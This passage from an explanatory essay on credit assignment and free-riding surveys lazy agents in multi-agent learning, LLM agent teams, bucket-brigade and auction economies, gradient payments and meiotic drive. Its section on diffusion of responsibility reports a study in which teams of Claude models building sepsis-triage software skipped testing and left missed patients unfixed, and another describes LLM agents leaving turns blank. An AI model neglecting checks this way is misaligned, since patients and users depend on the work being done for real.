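where *N* is the number of agents. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes a simple team task in which the chance that a single trial moves the policies in the right direction falls exponentially as agents join.

Large teams can perform badly solely because a shared reward carries too little information about what each member did. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues trained agents that pooled their rewards and divided them equally. In one game the agents collected apples, which grew back faster if someone cleaned a nearby river. Agents that cleaned therefore earned as much as teammates that collected apples. Teams of two or four did best. In the team of four, the two cleaners each took a different part of the river, but in a team of six, two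 of the three cleaners mostly went to the same part. Radke and colleagues prove that a reward averaged over more members carries less information about what any one of them did.

Engineers can restore part of the missing derivative if they have a mathematical model of the environment. Yang and Liu did this for cloud computing and power supply, where existing models give an efficient state for the whole system. They differentiated the distance from that state with respect to each agent's action. This gives a signal whose noise does not grow with the size of the team. Using this signal, teams of up to 1,500 agents converged within 10 rounds of training on average.

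### The lazy agent

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) described the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds where each agent could see only a few squares around it. When a single central network chose both agents' actions, training could end with one agent active and the other idle. They explained that one agent learns something useful first, and the other's exploration then interferes with the first and lowers the team's reward. They gave the example of a two-player soccer team rewarded for goals, in which the weaker player learns to avoid taking shots.

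Suppose agent A succeeds alone in 90% of trials. Agent B has not learned the task, and its attempts to help cut the success rate to 60%. B's expected reward is 0.9 if it stays idle and 0.6 if it tries, so staying idle is its best response. At B's current skill, this is also best for the team.

But suppose that B, with practice, could raise the success rate to 98%. Let *q* be the probability that B tries and *k* its skill, from 0 to 1. The expected reward is

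0.9(1 − *q*) + *q*(0.6 + 0.38*k*).

Its derivative with respect to *q* is 0.38*k* − 0.3, which is negative until skill reaches about 0.79. Its derivative with respect to *k* is 0.38*q*, so B improves quickly only if it tries often. If B starts with no skill and tries half the time, small gradient steps on both quantities bring *q* to zero when *k* has reached only about 0.18. If B instead starts by trying 90% of the time, its skill passes 0.79 and both quantities then climb to 1.

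These steps use exact derivatives, so noise does not explain B's idleness. B is in a poor local optimum, like the three weights that shrank to zero together. Once B is skilled, it has no incentive to idle, because idling would cut the success rate from 98% to 90%.

In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues prove that if agents share one reward and learn at the same time, their separate policy-gradient updates are identical to those of one learner that controls all the agents' policies. The team therefore follows the gradient of a single objective, as a single network does, and can get stuck at a local optimum.

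In their example, the first agent can take a safe reward of 5 or enter a second round, where the team gains 10 if the two agents' choices match and loses 10 if they differ. If the second agent chooses almost at random, the first does best to take the safe reward, and the second then has no reason to settle on a choice. Training typically moved toward this outcome at first, but all ten runs ended with a reward close to 10. The policies never gave any action a probability of exactly zero, so the first agent still occasionally entered the second round, where the second agent could learn.

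Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was to split the team's value among the agents. Their method learns a value for each action, which estimates the future reward that will follow it. They gave each agent its own value network and trained the sum to predict the team's reward:

*Q*(team) ≈ *Q*₁(*h*₁, *a*₁) + *Q*₂(*h*₂, *a*₂).

Here *h*ᵢ is what agent *i* has seen and done so far. Derivatives pass back through the sum into both networks. In a game called Fetch, the team earned 3 points for picking up an item and 5 for delivering it. After training, each agent's value rose mainly before its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the agents received no signal showing which of them had earned the points.

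Across seven tasks, with ten runs of each, the designs that split the value among individual agents did much better than a plain central network or agents that learned separately from the team's reward. Even with this split, an agent became lazy in the version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, unless the two agents shared their weights, so that whatever one learned the other learned too.

The two agents' values add up to the team's total, much as the partners' pay added up to their output, but the values estimate how much each agent contributed and are not payments. Neither agent gains by doing less, because the pair of actions that maximises each agent's own value also maximises the total, and no agent subtracts a cost from its value.

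### Idleness with a private cost

An agent may therefore be idle because noise hides its usefulness, because the team is stuck in a poor equilibrium, or because idleness saves it a private cost. Only the last is moral hazard. Two tests help separate these causes.

| Cause of idleness | Does averaging over many more trials cure it? | Does starting from a good joint solution cure it? |
|---|---|---|
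| Noisy credit | Yes | Not reliably, since noise can push the team away again |
| Poor equilibrium | No | Yes |
| Private cost | No | No |

Agents have private costs when each agent's reward includes a penalty that the others don't share. For example, engineers might penalize each language model in a team for the tokens (pieces of text) it writes. Suppose one model answers questions and another can check the answers. A check raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 90%, a correct answer is worth 1, and the token penalty for a check is 0.06. Checking is worthwhile for the team because the expected gain of 0.10 exceeds the penalty.

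| What the checker receives | Its gain from checking |
|---|---|
| Whole reward, minus its own charge | 0.04 |
| Half the reward, minus its own charge | −0.01 |
| Half of what remains after all charges | 0.02 |

Like the two partners, the checker shirks only when it receives half the benefit but bears the whole charge. Software designers can easily avoid this by giving every agent the whole reward.

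Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study teams in which each agent receives the whole shared reward minus its own cost:

*u*ᵢ = *R*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) − *c*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ).

They measure free-riding in a pair of agents by the difference between their costs. These costs can differ without any loss to the team. In one of their examples, the reward is 1 if at least one agent works, and working has a cost of 0.4. They count it as free-riding when only one agent works, but a second worker would add 0.4 to the team's costs and nothing to the reward.

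Whether agents make too little effort can also depend on how many times the total payoff counts the shared reward. In another of their examples, two robots push an object toward a target at distance 1. The shared reward is −(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1)²/2, and pushing with force *a*ᵢ subtracts *a*ᵢ²/2 from that robot's own payoff. In the ordinary equilibrium, each robot pushes with a force of 1/3. If one owner benefits from the object's placement, the total counts the reward once, and 1/3 is also the best force. If each robot has a separate owner who benefits, the total counts the reward twice, and the best force is 0.4. The robots then push too little because each ignores the benefit to the other's owner.

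Qu and colleagues' version of the cooking game Overcooked comes closer to moral hazard. The team gained 1 point when an agent picked up an onion and 10 when the onion went into a pot, while each agent lost 0.2 for every move and 2 for every collision. When Qu and colleagues trained the agents separately with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, one agent always ended up avoiding moves while its partner did the work.

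To reduce free-riding, Qu and colleagues make each agent wary of relying on its partner. Each agent trains against an adversary that takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's payoff, but is penalised for departing from the real partner's behaviour. An idle agent does very badly if its partner stops working, so it learns to contribute. They prove that, in two-player games of this kind, enough of this risk aversion rules out any equilibrium in which free-riding exceeds a chosen level. In Overcooked, both agents trained this way did work, and they scored higher than pairs trained with ordinary PPO.

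Each Overcooked agent had its own payoff and was penalized for its own moves, and the team did worse than it could have. It is less clear that the agents' effort was hidden. The shared reward did not identify who had carried the onion, but the game counted each agent's moves to apply the penalty, so its designers could have waived it for useful moves. The experiment changed the training method but kept the penalty, so it does not show how much of the idleness the penalty caused. Similar idle policies appeared in a game of tag whose only stated reward was a shared point for each catch. In that game, the risk-averse agents did slightly worse with their training partners and better with new ones.

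### Lazy agents in teams of language models

Two language models can also divide a problem, with one planning and the other calculating. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, an existing method that trains such a pair on mathematics. The models take turns, and every turn receives credit based on whether the final answer is correct. As training went on, the calculating model often left its turn blank or merely summarised the plan. Accuracy on one test fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after.

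Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness partly to the training formula, which divides the update from each conversation by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn one both reach the correct answer, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. Training therefore favours short successes, and a blank reply is one way to end a conversation sooner. Their explanation has a gap. They say the formula also penalises short failures less, but by the same arithmetic it penalises each turn in a short failure more.

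In either case the division applies to the whole conversation and penalizes neither agent for its own effort. Both agents are also the same network with different instructions, so training adjusts one set of weights toward one outcome. Zhang and colleagues removed the division, added credit for turns that influenced the next one, and rewarded the calculating agent for discarding its earlier work when that helped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 58.4% accuracy over seven tests, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single trained agent. Restoring only the division lowered accuracy on all four tests they reported.

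The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under a shared reward as an open problem because an almost silent agent receives the same credit as the others. But equal credit after one trial does not favour silence on average, as the button game shows.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning and another, the Solver, gives the answer. The Solver also answers alone, and the method subtracts the reward for that answer from the Thinker's reward. If the Solver is right both times, the Thinker's credit is 1 − 1 = 0, whereas a shared reward would have reinforced whatever the Thinker wrote.

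Li and colleagues present this subtraction as a way to discourage free-riding. They also prove that it leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, provided the Solver's solo answer does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. The shared reward was then already correct on average, so the subtraction can help only by reducing noise. On the MATH500 test, all four models in the main comparison improved by a modest 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward. On another test, AMC23, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5.

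Shared credit can also work well without such corrections. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all copies of one language model. Every token received credit for the collective result, with no estimate of any agent's contribution. Average scores on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%, even though a shirking agent would avoid that kind of effort.

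### Diffusion of responsibility

Agents in a team can leave work undone even if nobody trained them together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose a balance.

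In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Software written by teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than software written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

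Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social-psychology term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis across five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers observed the behaviours but did not control them, so the figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. For the news task, the figure was only 16%, and the result was not statistically significant.

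The experiment did not penalize individual agents for effort, such as the tokens they used in testing, and no agent had its own reward or a goal that conflicted with the others'. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the programmers kept to their assigned tasks, which is sensible when following instructions but can leave nobody responsible for the whole.

The results of the remedies are also evidence against moral hazard. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This did not reward the lead for testing or reduce the effort it took. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, which suggests that the teams lacked a clear assignment of the job rather than a reason to do it.

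## Systems whose parts are paid

The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams left work undone even though none of them had its own payoff. Other designers have built markets inside learning systems, where components earn money, spend it and lose influence when they run out. The money is only a number in the program, but it gives each component its own payoff because a component's income determines how much it does next.

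### Rules that pay one another

In the 1970s John Holland began to study learning classifier systems, programs whose behaviour comes from many small rules. Each rule has a condition and an action. When a message on a shared board matches the condition, the rule can post a new message, and some messages are commands to act. The rules bid against one another for the right to post (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025, *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*).

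Holland shared out the reward by a method called the bucket brigade, named after a line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. A rule that produces a good output receives money from outside. It pays some of this to the rule that activated it, which in turn pays the rule before it. An early rule can therefore earn something even if the reward comes many steps later.

Suppose rules A, B and C act in turn, and C's action earns a reward of 10. Each time a rule acts, it pays a tenth of its money to the rule before it. All three start with nothing. After the first run C has 10. In the second run C pays 1 to B and collects another 10, which leaves it with 19. In the third, B pays 0.1 to A, and C pays 1.9 to B. After many runs each rule holds about 100, and takes in and pays out about 10 per run.

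Another rule, P, might post a useless message whenever A posts a message. B needs the information in A's message, but B's condition matches both messages, so B divides its payment between A and P.

| Rule | Reward if this rule is removed | Income per run before P arrives | Income per run after P arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| P | 10 | – | 5 |

P now earns as much as A and contributes nothing. It also reduces A's wealth from 100 to 50, so A's bid falls from 10 to 5. If a useless rival bids 8 for the same opportunity, it now outbids A, and the whole chain stops earning.

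Demski calls such rules parasites in *The Credit Assignment Problem* and reports that they were hard to get rid of. Taking the economic analogy seriously would require each rule to judge which others deserved payment, but the rules were supposed to be tiny fragments of thought, too simple for that. Some researchers gave up on payments between rules. In the "Pittsburgh" style of classifier system, evolution selects complete sets of rules by their overall performance. A useless rule can still survive inside a good set, but it can't accumulate payments at the expense of the others.

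Demski describes backpropagation as essentially the correct version of the bucket brigade. Both start from the final result and pass credit back along a chain. The bucket brigade rewards a rule for having been active at the right moment, while backpropagation multiplies the credit at each link by the rate at which the earlier part changes the later one. In the example, changing P's message has no effect on what B does, so the derivative is zero and P gets no credit. Backpropagation requires parts whose effects vary smoothly, whereas a classifier rule either fires or doesn't.

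The parasite, P, has its own payoff, the payment scheme can't detect that it contributes nothing, and the system suffers. The scheme is paying the wrong rule, but P isn't shirking, because it could not have done any useful work and saves no effort by doing none.

### Owning and selling the world

Later designers tried to fix the economy itself. According to Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, Jürgen Schmidhuber let components choose their own bids and required that any money one component received be paid by another. Eric Baum then added strict property rights in his Hayek machine.

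In the Hayek machine, components bid at each step for the right to act on the world. The highest bidder pays the current owner, acts, collects any reward that follows and sells the right at the next auction. A component makes a profit if it leaves the world in a state that others will pay more for.

Suppose A buys the world for 3, does its work and sells to B for 7. B improves it further and sells to C for 9, and C collects the reward of 10. Their profits are 4, 2 and 1. To get between A and B, a parasite must outbid B by paying more than 7. But it doesn't change the world, so B will still pay only 7. The parasite loses money on every deal and eventually can't bid, whereas under the bucket brigade it could earn money just by being present when something useful happened.

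Conservation of money supports this result. If the program credited A with 12 when the buyer had paid only 7, A's work would look more valuable than any reward could justify, and A would in turn bid too much. Components could then get rich by trading with one another while the system as a whole earned nothing.

In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum described three effects of the price mechanism. The price comes to estimate the future reward from using a component, the auction picks the component with the highest estimate, and a new component can enter only if it is expected to do better than its direct competitors. Baum tested the system on Blocks World, a simulated planning problem of moving blocks between stacks. The system had to discover that the goal was to copy a stack, and some tasks resembled the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player has to undo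 and rebuild piles in a particular order.

Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, reported that the machine learned to solve more complex Blocks World problems than any earlier learning algorithm. Given intermediate rewards and some simple features, it learned to solve arbitrary Blocks World problems efficiently. Baum (2000) later applied it to Rubik's cube and to Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam.

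Incentives in these markets work by selection, much as bankruptcy removes badly run firms. The components don't calculate their own advantage. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe them as programs drawn from a large collection, and training changes each program's wealth. A program that makes losses has less to bid with and acts less often.

A program can still be idle in one way, by buying the world and holding on to it, which blocks the others. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small rent, a fixed fraction of its wealth, at every step. The rent penalizes idleness, whereas in moral hazard the agent bears a cost for effort.

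### Modules that bid in an auction

Baum's experiments left open whether components that pursue their own profits would do what was best for the whole system. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved that they can, for a particular auction. Each module in their system can take one action that changes the state of the world, such as moving left. In each state the modules bid, and the highest bidder acts.

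They used the Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Nobody then gains by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. If it is worth 8 to you and the best rival bid is 5, any bid above 5 wins it for 5. If the best rival bid is 9, you could win only by paying more than the item is worth. A winning module's income from one step is

reward + γ · (highest bid at the next state) − (second-highest bid at this state),

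where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later income count for less. Modules that lose the auction receive nothing.

The right bid for a module is the total future reward expected if it acts now and the best modules act afterwards. When every module bids this amount, the auction always selects the best action. Chang and colleagues prove that these bids form an equilibrium. They could not prove the stronger claim that each bid is best whatever the other modules do, because the value of winning depends on what later modules will pay.

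The auction can also have bad equilibria. Suppose acting is worth 1 to one module and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays the second's bid of 0 and gains 1. The second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2, so neither can gain by changing its bid, and the system keeps choosing the worse action.

A Vickrey auction can also create money. If the two highest bids at the next state are 100 and 0.6, the seller receives 100 and the buyer pays 0.6. Chang and colleagues call the resulting distortion a market bubble. To fix both problems, they gave every module a clone with the same ability. In equilibrium a module and its clone make the same bid, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal and the auction creates no money. The clone also makes it risky to bid far above the true value.

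In the simplest experiment, four actions gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Modules with clones learned bids closer to these values than modules under three other arrangements, and they chose the best action most reliably. In a second experiment, the modules had to cross a row of states to reach a single reward of 0.8 at the end. Systems without clones failed to find the best route. In one such system, bids shrank almost to zero toward the start of the row, so the early steps earned almost nothing. In another, bubbles formed and the module for moving left outbid the one for moving right.

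Chang and colleagues also constructed a case in which a useful module gets too little credit. In state 1, module X can earn 0.5 and move the system to state 0, or module Y can earn 0.3 and keep it in state 1. In state 0, Y can earn 0.5 and return the system to state 1. Alternating between the states earns 0.5 per step, compared with 0.3 for staying in state 1. In this version of the auction, a seller receives only the second-highest bid. Only Y can gain anything in state 0, so without clones the second-highest bid there is zero, and X is paid nothing for moving the system there. X therefore bids only its immediate reward of 0.5 in state 1. If later rewards count fully, Y bids 0.8, because it earns 0.3 and can then sell state 1 back to itself for X's bid of 0.5. Y wins every auction in state 1, so the system stays there.

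Here the modules have their own payoffs, and the system performs worse than it would if X received full credit. But X saves nothing by not acting. It would act if its bid were high enough to win, which is what happens when clones are added.

The modules can also be more complicated than single moves. In one task, the system chose rotations and shifts to straighten images of handwritten digits before a fixed classifier labeled them. The reward was 1 for a correct label, and the average reward after training was 0.933. In another task, the modules were ready-made skills for getting through a door and reaching a green or a blue goal. When the reward switched from one goal to the other, the market adapted faster than a single network that chose among the same skills. More of the single network's weights changed, and by larger amounts. Chang and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that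 separate payoffs make it easier to change one part without disturbing the rest.

### A market outside and a command economy inside

In *Decentralized reinforcement learning*, Chang and Kaushik (2020) compare ordinary training to a command economy, in which a central authority decides what to produce and who gets the proceeds. The objective corresponds to that authority, since it determines the updates of all the parameters together. In their auction, credit instead moves through separate sales.

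Each module decides its bids with a small neural network, trained by gradient steps to increase the module's income. The weights inside a module therefore still share one payoff, as the weights of an ordinary network do. Conflicts can arise between modules but not between the weights of one module, just as a firm can compete in a market while its managers direct the work inside it.

The auction with clones conserves money, yet every module earns the full value it adds. This is consistent with Holmström's impossibility result, which applies when pay can depend only on the team's total output. In the auction, bidders see the state the previous module left, so the price can reflect that module's work separately.

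Suppose the designers charge modules for computing time. A module can spend an extra 0.04 to do its step carefully, which raises the value of the next state from 0.5 to 0.6. If bidders can see the difference, they pay the module 0.1 more for careful work, so it spends the extra 0.04. If they can't, they offer the same price either way, so the module saves 0.04 by being careless and the system loses a net 0.06.

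That would be moral hazard by all four tests, inside a program with no human worker. Chang and colleagues' model avoids it because computing is free and every bidder sees the state, but both conditions could plausibly fail. Engineers often want to limit computation. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe some markets whose agents see only part of the state, and they also suggest markets in which language models bid to add a step to a shared chain of reasoning. A later bidder in such a market might find it hard to tell careful work from careless work.

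Qi, Su and colleagues return to the idea in *Economy of Minds* (2026). Their agents bid in auctions for the right to act, pay one another and accumulate wealth from rewards, and new agents are created by mutating the successful ones. In such a system, an agent that cut costs in a way buyers didn't notice would become richer and could pass the behavior on to its descendants.

### Neurons that pay for their connections

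*Cortical prediction markets* (Balduzzi, 2014) already includes a cost of effort. It models neurons as traders that seek the most reward for the resources they use on connections. These resources are a more convincing private cost than weight decay in an artificial network, because a brain actually uses energy to maintain and operate its connections.

A model neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires when its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold. Its score is

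(reward signal) × (total input − threshold) − (cost of its connections),

where the first part counts only when it fires. In one version of the model the cost is *w*²/(2η) for a connection of strength *w*, and a larger η makes connections cheaper. The best strength for a connection is then η times the average reward signal when both the sending and the receiving neuron fire, with a zero for all other occasions.

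Balduzzi also treats each connection as a trader. When a neuron fires, it divides the reward among the connections in proportion to the input each one supplied. If two connections supply 3 and 2 units and the reward signal is 2, they receive 6 and 4. The payments add up to the total of 10, but this does not create the partners' problem from Holmström's model, because the neuron registers each connection's input separately. As in piecework, a connection that supplies one more unit receives the full 2 that the unit earns.

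The neuron's own payoff is harder to get right. Most neurons in the brain are far from any reward, so Balduzzi wants each one to be useful to the neurons that receive its signals. Because a neuron has no access to those neurons' rewards, its payoff is instead based on feedback connections, which record how often other neurons fire together with it. Balduzzi compares this to paying musicians according to recorded sales when people also download their music without paying.

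Balduzzi notes that the record of a neuron's benefit to the rest of the brain may be too low or too high. Suppose a connection is worth 1 to the rest of the brain per unit of strength, and a connection of strength *w* has a cost of *w*²/2. If feedback records the full benefit, the neuron sets the strength to 1 and the net benefit is 0.5. If feedback records only half of the benefit, the neuron sets the strength to 1/2 and the net benefit is 0.375. These are the same figures as for each of the two partners who split their output. If the record is too high, the neuron makes the connection too strong. A neuron that fires alongside others without influencing them might be rewarded like a parasite in the bucket brigade.

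This neuron has its own payoff and a private cost, and its reward depends on only an indirect measure of its contribution. If that measure understates the contribution, the neuron does too little and the brain is worse off. In principle, this satisfies all four conditions. Unlike in Holmström's team, the neuron is under-rewarded because its contribution is measured poorly, not because a fixed total must be divided, so better feedback could fix the problem without an outside owner.

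Balduzzi tested the feedback in two small simulated networks. One had to anticipate where a target at the edge of its visual field was heading, and the other had to move the centre of its vision onto an object. Only the final layer received rewards. The other layers either learned from feedback or kept their random starting connections.

| Network | What learned | Accuracy | Correct actions per 1,000 time steps |
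|---|---|---|---|
| Target tracking | Final layer only | 95% | 243 |
| Target tracking | All layers | 98% | 672 |
| Moving the gaze | Final layer only | 93% | 80 |
| Moving the gaze | All layers | 95% | 207 |

Payment through feedback made the networks act correctly two to three times as often, but nobody could have observed moral hazard in these experiments, even if the full model allows it. The unpaid neurons' connections could not change at all, so the comparison doesn't show that unpaid neurons shirk. The experiments also replaced the cost of connections with a simpler rule that kept a fixed number of the strongest connections in each layer, so neurons could not save resources by making fewer. In both networks the feedback connections ended up closely matching the forward ones, so the payments were probably about right for these easy tasks.

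### Gradients as payments

Prices and gradients are closely related. If a workshop makes two nails from each unit of iron and nails sell for 3, it can pay up to 6 for each unit of iron, which is the chain rule applied to prices. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that in a market with a fixed network of producers, backpropagation can compute all the prices from what the final consumers will pay.

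They also prove that a standard type of neural network can be written as a market. In the proof, only agents that perform the operations of the network's existing layers receive money, so it shows that a market could represent a trained network, but not that trading would find one. They acknowledge that blindly trying large numbers of agents is less efficient than following gradients, and that the market must store many more agents than it uses.

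*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2025) goes further by proposing the gradient itself as the incentive for self-interested agents with private costs. In the first version, a planner would compute the derivative of the overall loss with respect to each agent's action, reverse its sign and send the result to the agent as its incentive. Grassi claimed that every agent would then serve the common goal, whatever the others did.

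Grassi's own example shows what is wrong with this. Two agents choose numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ that should add up to a target *Y*, and a penalty discourages the use of *x*₁. The second agent's incentive is

*G*₂ = −2(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *Y*).

If *Y* is 10 and *x*₁ is 0, the second agent's best choice is 10. The incentive *G*₂ is 0 at 10, 2 at 9, and 20 at 0. The first version therefore finds the right answer only by setting the incentive to zero. An agent that maximised *G*₂ would instead leave the error uncorrected, because the gradient is largest where the error is largest.

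A revised version corrects the mistake. The gradient is now the rate at which an agent's payoff changes with its action, and not the payoff itself. The agent receives a payment

*t*ᵢ = −(system loss) + *h*ᵢ,

and then subtracts its private cost. The term *h*ᵢ is a fee or bonus that does not depend on the agent's own action.

For the two workers in the earlier example, the system loss is minus the output, so a fee of 1 makes this payment the same as the outside owner's contract. The planner doesn't need to know anyone's costs, because each agent already takes its own costs into account.

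The revised claim is also weaker. Grassi proves that the best joint outcome is the only equilibrium when the overall loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped), but no longer asserts that each agent's choice is best whatever the others do. The payments don't have to add up to what the team produces, so the planner has to cover any difference. If ten workers together produced 10 and each were paid the entire output, the payments would cost 100, and the planner would have to recover 90 in fees.

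Grassi compared the scheme with one in which each agent bears its own cost and an equal share of the system loss. With 100 agents, the full payments gave a loss 9.1 times lower. With five producers with different costs, the loss was 1.6 times lower. On a non-convex loss, the scheme did 45% better than equal sharing but ended 62% above the best possible loss. Neural network losses are also non-convex, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

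So a gradient can guide agents with private costs to the best result if it is the slope of a suitable payment. This does not make the gradient in ordinary training a payment. The update rule changes a weight by the derivative whether or not the weight benefits, and the weight has no private cost for a payment to compensate.

When suppliers report their own costs, a price equal to marginal cost can reward them for overstating those costs. Suppose a buyer needs 10 units from two suppliers, and producing *x* units costs each supplier *x*²/2. The cheapest plan is to buy 5 units from each. The marginal cost is then 5, and at that price each supplier makes a profit of 12.5. If one supplier claims that its costs are twice as high, the buyer takes only 3.33 units from it, but the price rises to 6.67 and the supplier's profit rises to 16.7.

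*Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026) compares this kind of pricing with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges or pays each participant according to its effect on everyone else. No participant gains by misreporting costs under that mechanism, but it takes much longer to compute. Simple pricing requires solving only one optimisation problem. It does not guarantee honest reports, but the paper argues that a false report rarely benefits a participant in complicated tasks. This problem does not arise for a network's weights, because backpropagation does not rely on reports from them.

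### Outside workers who supply gradients

When different people run the computers that train a network, their private costs are literal, since they pay for the machines and electricity. Each person computes a gradient from some of the data and sends it to the project, which combines the gradients into one update. The project's organizers see only the numbers they receive.

Suppose 100 people contribute to a project that averages their gradients. If one of them sends a list of zeros instead of a typical gradient, the update is 1% smaller. Nobody would notice, since honest gradients also differ from one batch to the next. That person saves the full cost of computing a gradient, while everyone shares the slower progress. If they all do the same, training stops. This arrangement has every feature of Holmström's team, including members who may prefer not to pay for their share of the work.

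Paying for each submission does not solve the problem unless someone checks the work. Suppose an honest gradient costs 6 to compute and the project pays 8 for it. An honest contributor earns 2, while one who sends made-up numbers keeps all 8 unless caught. If the only penalty is losing the payment, the project has to check at least three quarters of submissions to make honesty as profitable as cheating. If contributors also forfeit a deposit of 22 when caught, checking one in five is enough. The project could check an update by measuring the loss on fresh examples before and after applying it, but a single honest update may improve the loss too little to distinguish from chance.

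*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) proposes payments between pairs of participants, with no central server to calculate or collect them. The payments are meant to make honest gradients the most profitable choice and to discourage free-riding. An earlier scheme required participants to report how well the model did on their own data, and a dishonest participant could falsify that report as well as the gradient. The new payments instead use a second-order difference, the difference between successive changes, so that ordinary optimisation error affects the payment less and manipulation is easier to distinguish.

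Manipulation is a wider problem than laziness. A participant might do all the calculations and still send a false gradient to pull the shared model toward a result that suits their own data. This conflict is over what the model should do, so paying for the participant's electricity would not remove it.

In both cases the incentive problem is between the people who run the machines. When a contributor sends made-up numbers, the update rule applies them to the weights as it would a real gradient, and the network gets worse without any shirking by the weights.

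## Genes that raise their own transmission at the organism's expense

People designed the payment rules for classifier systems and auctions. Nobody designed a payoff for genes, but the number of copies they leave works like one. A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how an organism develops, and it has no aims. Still, variants that leave more copies become more common, whether or not they help the organism.

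### Fair inheritance

Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, puts only one copy into each egg or sperm. If the two copies are different variants, each variant normally reaches half of the offspring.

In a population of constant size, an animal has two surviving offspring on average, because every offspring has two parents. A carrier of a rare variant passes it to half its offspring on average, so a variant with no effect reaches 2 × 0.5 = 1 offspring per carrier and stays rare. A variant that gives carriers 10% more offspring reaches 1.1 and spreads, while one that gives them 10% fewer reaches 0.9 and dies out.

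Since the share is fixed at one half, a variant can spread, except by luck, only by causing its carriers to have more offspring. The genes in an animal are then like Groves's employees, who each receive a fixed share of the organisation's payoff and bear no private cost.

Natural selection assigns credit much more crudely than backpropagation. It has no derivative for each gene, and every gene in an animal succeeds or fails with the whole animal. But sexual reproduction combines a gene with different genes in each generation, and recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, separates it from its neighbours. Over many generations, the good and bad effects of those other genes average out, much as the other agent's choices did in the button game.

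### Variants that reach more than half

Biologists call it meiotic drive when a gene variant reaches more than half of a carrier's offspring. In *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) report it in plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals, and argue that it is more common than biologists used to think. Many of these variants, called drivers, disable sperm or spores that lack them. Others exploit female meiosis, in which only one of the four products becomes an egg. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) explains that a variant gains an advantage in transmission by entering the egg more often than its rival. One such variant in maize reaches about 70% to 83% of a female carrier's offspring.

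A driver can spread even if it does a lot of harm. Suppose a variant reaches 90% of its carriers' offspring, but carriers have 40% fewer offspring than other animals. Each carrier then has

2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.08

offspring with the variant. While it is rare, the variant becomes 8% more common in each generation, or about ten times as common after 30 generations. An unrelated gene in the same animal still reaches only half of the offspring, so its figure is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

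Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, give the general condition for a variant that has these effects in both sexes. If the variant reaches a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of the offspring, and carriers lose a fraction *c* of their offspring, it spreads when

(1 + *t*)(1 − *c*) > 1.

In the example, *t* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.4. A variant that reached every offspring could spread at any cost below one half.

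A gene's success is the organism's success multiplied by the gene's share of it. If that share is fixed, the gene has no payoff separate from the organism's. A driver does have one, because it can increase its share while the organism does worse. More generally, a part has its own payoff when it can persist in a way that doesn't depend on the whole succeeding. The parasitic rules in the bucket brigade could do this because they earned money without improving the system's results.

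### The t haplotype in house mice

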